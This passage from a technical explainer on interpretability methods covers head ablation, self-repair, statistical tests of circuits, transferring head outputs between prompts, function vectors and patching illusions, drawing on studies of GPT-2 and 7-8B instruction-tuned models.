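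Later heads can then lose information from their values, but they still attend to the same places.

The choice of ablation matters a great deal for previous-token heads. Induction heads depend on these heads for their keys, so removing a previous-token head should stop an induction head from finding the right position. A full ablation would show this effect, but a pattern-preserving ablation restores the induction head's original attention pattern, so the previous-token head can appear unimportant.

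Pattern-preserving ablation helps distinguish a head that moves information from one that influences where other heads attend. Olsson and colleagues used it in their head ablations on small models. In the models without MLPs, induction heads seemed to account for almost all of the improvement in prediction between early and late tokens in a text. With full ablation, removing a head that only helped induction heads attend could have caused the same loss.

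Huang used full ablation, which lets the attention patterns of later heads change. Repeating the ablation with those patterns held fixed would be useful for the four selected heads in the first two layers. If most of the effect of ablating them disappeared, they would matter mainly because they influence where later heads attend. The test would be useless for L11H0 because no attention layers follow it.

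### Later heads can compensate

Removing a head can also have almost no effect even when the head does what researchers think it does. Wang and colleagues removed the three Name Mover Heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which copy the right name, all together. The difference between the logits of the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, though the researchers had expected the model to fail.

Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues identified eight of them, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the ablation, four already behaved much like the main Name Movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. Another favoured the wrong name, and the last attended to the second mention of the wrong name and lowered its logit. The eight heads didn't share one function beforehand, so "backup" describes what they did after the ablation better than what they did before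 it. Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to losing components, but they didn't test this.

Some of the compensation has a simpler cause. L10H7 and L11H10, which work differently from the backup heads, normally suppress a name that earlier layers already predict. Without the Name Mover Heads, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker when it reaches them, so they suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues calculated that these two heads account for 39% of the compensation.

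Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared what each head in Pythia-1B adds directly to the logits with how much the logits change when the head's output is replaced with its output on another text. If a head adds 2 to a logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this pattern on the tokens they affected most, although the repair was usually incomplete.

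If other heads can take over from the one being tested, researchers can remove those heads first. Wang and colleagues removed L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9 from the 26 heads they proposed as the circuit for their task, which left a logit difference of 2.12. Removing L5H5 as well reduced it to 0.97. L5H5 therefore contributed 1.15 when the other induction heads were absent, almost a third of the intact model's 3.56. A similar experiment on Huang's copying task would test whether L5H5 fell outside the top five because other heads could replace it.

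### Four heads removed together

Removing several heads at once gives a clearer result in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). Xu trained a 51-million-parameter transformer on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task. In the task, a secret code word appears in the text, followed by other material and then a request for the code. Four heads in the first layer stood out because their outputs began to vary with the code word as the model learned the task. When the model had to answer, these heads attended to the code word at least 42 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

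Xu zeroed the heads' outputs before the output multiplication, as in Huang's corrected method:

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – |
| H3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| H6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| H14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| H15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| H3, H6, H14 and H15 together | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads (H0, H1, H5 and H7) | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 0.714 |

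The four separate drops add up to 0.366, just over half of the joint drop. Someone who removed only H3 would probably conclude that it wasn't involved.

The matched control makes this much better evidence of a specific function than Huang's result. Removing the four selected heads raised the loss on ordinary stories from 1.706 to 1.823, and removing the four control heads raised it to 1.802. General prediction therefore suffered similarly in both cases, but the model lost its ability to retrieve the code only when the selected heads were removed.

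The joint drop can exceed the sum of the separate drops even if the heads don't replace one another, because accuracy has a threshold. Suppose that the right code word leads its nearest rival by 5 logits and each of the four heads adds 2 logits to that lead. Ablating any one head leaves a lead of 3, so accuracy doesn't change, but ablating all four puts the right word 3 logits behind, so accuracy falls to zero. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy would distinguish this case from compensation, because the four separate losses would add up to the joint loss, apart from the effects of normalisation.

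Normalisation can hide a head's importance even when no other component changes its behaviour. Olsson and colleagues warn that when two heads do something similar, the rescaling before the logits can partly make up for the loss of either one.

The choice of control also matters. Xu trained the model again from a different random start and, as a matched control, removed four heads from the last two layers, which lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing H3, H6, H14 and H15 from the first layer instead lowered it to 0.251, and Xu concluded that both models use these heads. But because the control heads came from the last two layers, they can't show whether removing any four first-layer heads would have lowered accuracy as much. There is also no particular reason for head numbers to correspond between models trained separately.

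In Xu's study of another model, similar in size to GPT-2 small, removing six of the selected heads cut accuracy on an induction task from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers, as a matched control, cut it to 10.6%, so more than a third of the apparent effect could be general damage to those layers. Three of the six were previous-token heads rather than induction heads, and removing any of those three alone lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

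### Statistical tests of circuits

To check whether they had found the right group of heads, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model, then compared the two. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by similar amounts. They did when the removed heads were random groups or whole categories, but a targeted search found groups whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the intact model's score. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use.

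Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed formal tests that compare a circuit with explicit baselines. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between components and tested three ideal properties:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit alone should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score.
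- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to two artificial circuits, compiled from known programs, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Two of the four were in GPT-2 small. One performs indirect object identification, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" so that the second year is later than the first. The remaining two were an induction circuit in a two-layer model and the docstring circuit from the model that contains head 1.4.

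| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | How often it beat the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | pass | pass | pass | identical by design |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail | 7% |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear | 10% |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main text reports a pass, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections mattered significantly more than the random ones.

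Three of the four discovered circuits did much worse than the full model. The fourth, for indirect object identification, came closer but still failed the equivalence test. Two of the four contained unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object identification circuit, and about half from the one for later years, without making either match the model less closely.

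The induction circuit's pass on the independence test deserves some caution, because a circuit passes when the data fail to show a relationship, which can also happen when there are too few data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. Their induction dataset had 40 sequences, and their measure of dependence, to three decimal places, was 0.001 both for this circuit and for two circuits that failed.

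They also ran easier tests, which compare each circuit with random ones. The induction and docstring circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections, and the two GPT-2 circuits matched it better than random circuits containing 90%. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. So the circuits, though incomplete or too large, include parts of the model that matter for the tasks.

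But the damage depended on what replaced the removed parts. For the GPT-2 circuits, Shi and colleagues used values from a similar prompt with the key words changed, such as a different starting year. With this method, replacing everything in the model did less damage than replacing only the circuit. This may be because replacing everything amounts to an ordinary run on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes values from two prompts, which never happens in a normal run. When they used zeros instead, replacing everything no longer did less damage than replacing only the circuit.

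## Moving a head's output into another prompt

A more demanding test than ablation is to take a head's output from one prompt and insert it into another that requires a different computation. If the head carries the instruction to add, its output from an addition prompt should push the model towards adding when inserted into a subtraction prompt.

A study from June 2026 applied this test to three instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 25 prompts for each of five tasks: arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying numbers (as odd or prime, for example), ordering dates and calculating times. Each task included competing requests, such as "before" and "after". None of the heads they tested cleanly transferred a computation, not even those that had passed every easier test.

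### Four kinds of evidence

The study separates four findings that researchers often treat as one:

1. Removing the head damages the task. The researchers used zero ablation and compared the fall in the correct answer's log-probability on the target task with the fall on the others.
2. Task information is readable from the head's output. A simple classifier averages the outputs for each label and assigns a new output to the nearest average.
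3. Restoring the output repairs the damage. After zeroing the head everywhere, the researchers put back its original output for the same prompt, but only at chosen positions.
4. Moving the output changes the computation in another prompt.

The third kind of evidence gives a repair score:

$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{damage with the head zeroed} - \text{damage after restoring it}}{\text{damage with the head zeroed}}$$

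The information that could be read from a head's output was weak evidence of what the head does. Heads picked at random from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well as the selected ones. The selected heads also did not always carry the relevant information. In Mistral, a classifier using the five heads selected for the date task recognised the task 93% of the time, but the top-ranked head, L25H12, distinguished "before" from "after" only 56% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time.

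Restoring a head's output at different positions shows when the model needs that head. On arithmetic, restoring the output of Qwen's head L23H12 at the answer positions repaired all the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 2%. The model therefore needs this head while giving its answer rather than while reading the request.

### Time addition in Qwen

The time prompts are questions about what time it is some number of hours before or after a given time. Removing the five heads selected for this task in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which reduces its probability to about 15% of its original value. On the other tasks, the drop was at most 0.486 nats.

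The top-ranked head was L0H0. Restoring its output in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. The model relies on L0H0 while it processes the request, so the head looked like a good candidate for carrying the operation.

The researchers then copied L0H0's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. For example, the subtraction prompt might ask for the time two hours before 5:00, and the addition prompt for the time two hours after. If L0H0's output signals addition, copying it should make the model favour 7:00, the addition prompt's answer, over 3:00. In the experiment, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability.

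The same-computation control raised the source answer by 1.338, more than the 1.209 rise from moving an addition signal into a subtraction prompt. In this control, both prompts ask for the same operation but differ in other ways, so replacing one subtraction signal with another should not produce a switch to addition. If the effects of importing another prompt's context and changing the operation simply add up, then changing the operation contributed 1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129, which leaves no increase for an addition signal to explain.

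Other answers rose too, including impossible ones. The source answer gained 1.489 relative to the correct answer, so the correct answer must have fallen by about 0.28. The patch seems to have disrupted the subtraction prompt without turning it into an addition prompt. L0H0 is in the first layer, where a head's only input is the tokens and their positions, so its output may well have brought in a mixture of the source prompt's words.

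### What the other controls exclude

A same-answer control tests whether the patch carried an answer instead of an operation. If moving a head's output from "4 + 5" makes the model say 9, the output may have carried the 9. Moving the head's output from "3 × 3" would check this, because the answer is the same but the operation is different. On Mistral's comparison task, the correct answer ranked first on 73.0% of prompts before the outputs of five heads were replaced with those from a prompt with the opposite relation, and on 64.5% afterward. The same-answer control reduced this share from 72.5% to 60.0%, so the drop wasn't specific to the relation.

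In a same-prompt control, the head receives its own original output, which should change nothing. If something does change, the patching procedure is disturbing the model. This control can miss other mistakes, such as the one in the ablation program Huang audited. That program edited numbers that didn't belong to any single head, and copying those numbers back into the same prompt would also have changed nothing.

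The individual heads with the strongest repair at prompt positions all failed the transfer test:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, classifying numbers | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
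| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

In the last row, a control with the same relation had a similar effect. The Llama comparison heads are more informative than the Qwen head because transferring their output did not move the source answer in the right direction, and the same-prompt control had an effect close to zero.

The researchers ran the full set of transfer controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. They don't rule out portable signals in untested heads, in MLPs or in several components together.

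Moving a head's output into another prompt can show what information the head passes on. In GPT-2 small, researchers studying indirect object identification moved the outputs of induction and duplicate-token heads between sentences. When the position of the repeated name differed, the drop in the model's preference for the right name was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the heads that receive this information. When the names differed but the position was the same, it was less than 8% as large. The comparison shows that these heads were passing on the repeated name's position, not the name itself.

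### Function vectors as a positive control

To check that its method could detect a signal that transfers between prompts, the June study used one already known to do so, the function vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) described how to extract it in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave a model several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then inserted each average into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' averages. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they used ten heads.

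When the prompt contained no examples, adding the vector to GPT-J's residual stream raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word X, it usually means", the model produced the opposite of X 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

In the June study, a function vector raised Qwen's success rate on the comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unclear. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the success rate stayed at zero. This positive control shows that the method can supply a missing instruction, but not that it can replace an existing one. That is a serious limitation, because the failed head transfers also had to override an explicit request.

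The researchers also trained a two-layer model on addition and subtraction from three different random starts. In one run, the model stored the operation compactly in its residual stream, and an intervention there raised the rate of successful overrides from 0.04 to 0.94. The best random intervention of the same size reached 0.33. The other two runs did not form a strong signal of this kind, so the researchers couldn't test the method on them. Even in the successful run, the intervention was on the residual stream rather than a single head's output.

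The researchers also asked Qwen to solve problems such as (a + b) × c. They added a direction that distinguished plus from minus, but the model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 trials each way. With no successes in 32 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to $1 - 0.025^{1/32}$, or about 11%. One of the two results is weaker because the intervention hardly affected the model. A parallel attempt on Llama failed before the researchers could add anything, and they rightly counted it as neither a success nor a failure.

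Function vectors can also depend on the format of the prompts they come from. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to vectors for the same concept from multiple-choice prompts. For example, a vector for opposites taken from open-ended English prompts made Llama 3.1 70B answer "sweet" for "salty". The equivalent vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which was part of the multiple-choice format.

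Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs grouped prompts by concept regardless of format. In all four models they tested, none of the top five such heads were among the top five by causal effect. Even a signal that transfers well can therefore depend on the kind of prompt it came from.

### A real function without a portable output

The transfer test may also be too strict. A head's function can lie in selecting where to attend, and its output contains only the result of that selection. For example, an induction head's output mostly represents the token it copies. Moving that output into another prompt would transfer the token but not the rule for finding it, even though the head would still be doing induction.

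Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found heads like this in Llama-70B. When the model has to find the fruit in a list, these heads attend to the fruit. The researchers took the heads' queries from such a prompt and inserted them into a prompt where the task was to find the vehicle in a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model favoured the item matching the transferred query in 86% of such tests. Moving the heads' outputs instead would presumably have carried over the fruit from the old list.

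In an ablation test, blocking 79 of these filter heads from attending to anything but the start token reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. When Sen Sharma and colleagues tried the query transfer on the heads behind function vectors, it worked only 0.2% of the time. So filter heads carry their transferable signal in their queries, while function-vector heads carry it in their outputs, and a test of outputs alone could miss the filter heads.

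Transfer also depends on the order of the prompt. When the question came before the list, moving the queries had almost no effect. The model could then check each item as it processed the list and store the result with that item, so it relied less on the filter heads.

The objection is correct that a failed transfer doesn't show a head has no role in a task. L0H0 clearly matters for time calculations in Qwen, and it might prepare information that later heads need. But this doesn't support the claim that L0H0's output carries the instruction to add. Anyone who thinks the instruction is in L0H0's query, or spread over several heads, can test that by moving the query or those heads' outputs instead, with the same controls.

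### When a successful transfer misleads

The opposite error is possible too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They were studying patches that replace an activation only along a chosen direction, and they illustrated the problem with a tiny network that copies its input $x$:

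$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \qquad\qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, although a nonzero value could affect the output.

An input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second input into the first, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The inputs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had moved the signal, even though the third unit did not change. The patch turned a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, into a change in the second, which is normally zero.

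Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used an optimisation method to search for a single direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured how far patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name:

| Where they patched | Best single direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that location |
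|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself (in the residual stream, the part that the three Name Mover Heads can't read). If the direction carries a real signal, removing this part should make little difference. That prediction held in the residual stream but not in the MLP. Replacing the entire MLP activation didn't help either, which suggests that this layer doesn't normally carry the information.

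Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third unit of the tiny network, which does carry the signal. After they removed its disconnected part, the patch moved the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Patching along a direction ordinarily requires rescaling what remains to length 1, and this result depends on omitting that step. With rescaling, both the third unit and the misleading direction pass the check, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The tiny network is therefore useful for illustrating the problem, but not for testing whether the check works.

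Wu and colleagues also noted that the MLP patches in GPT-2 small changed at most 4.2% of predictions, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues considered a shift of nearly 50% large for one component, since three such shifts would change the prediction. The −8% from replacing the whole activation seems the stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on how large a shift must be to count.

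Moving a head's whole output is less prone to this problem, since the head actually produced the inserted vector. Mixing activations from two prompts can still create an unnatural combination, though. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many common interventions push a model's activations outside their natural range, which can activate hidden pathways that seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

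Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. When the researchers searched for a direction that would switch the model between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways, provided the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range. The researchers could not identify the false successes from the distance between a patched activation and its natural neighbours.

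Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers, in which they forced neurons to stay within the range seen on ordinary prompts and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches seemed to depend on unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, where the search had to avoid the direction the model was thought to use. The check is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out such false successes.
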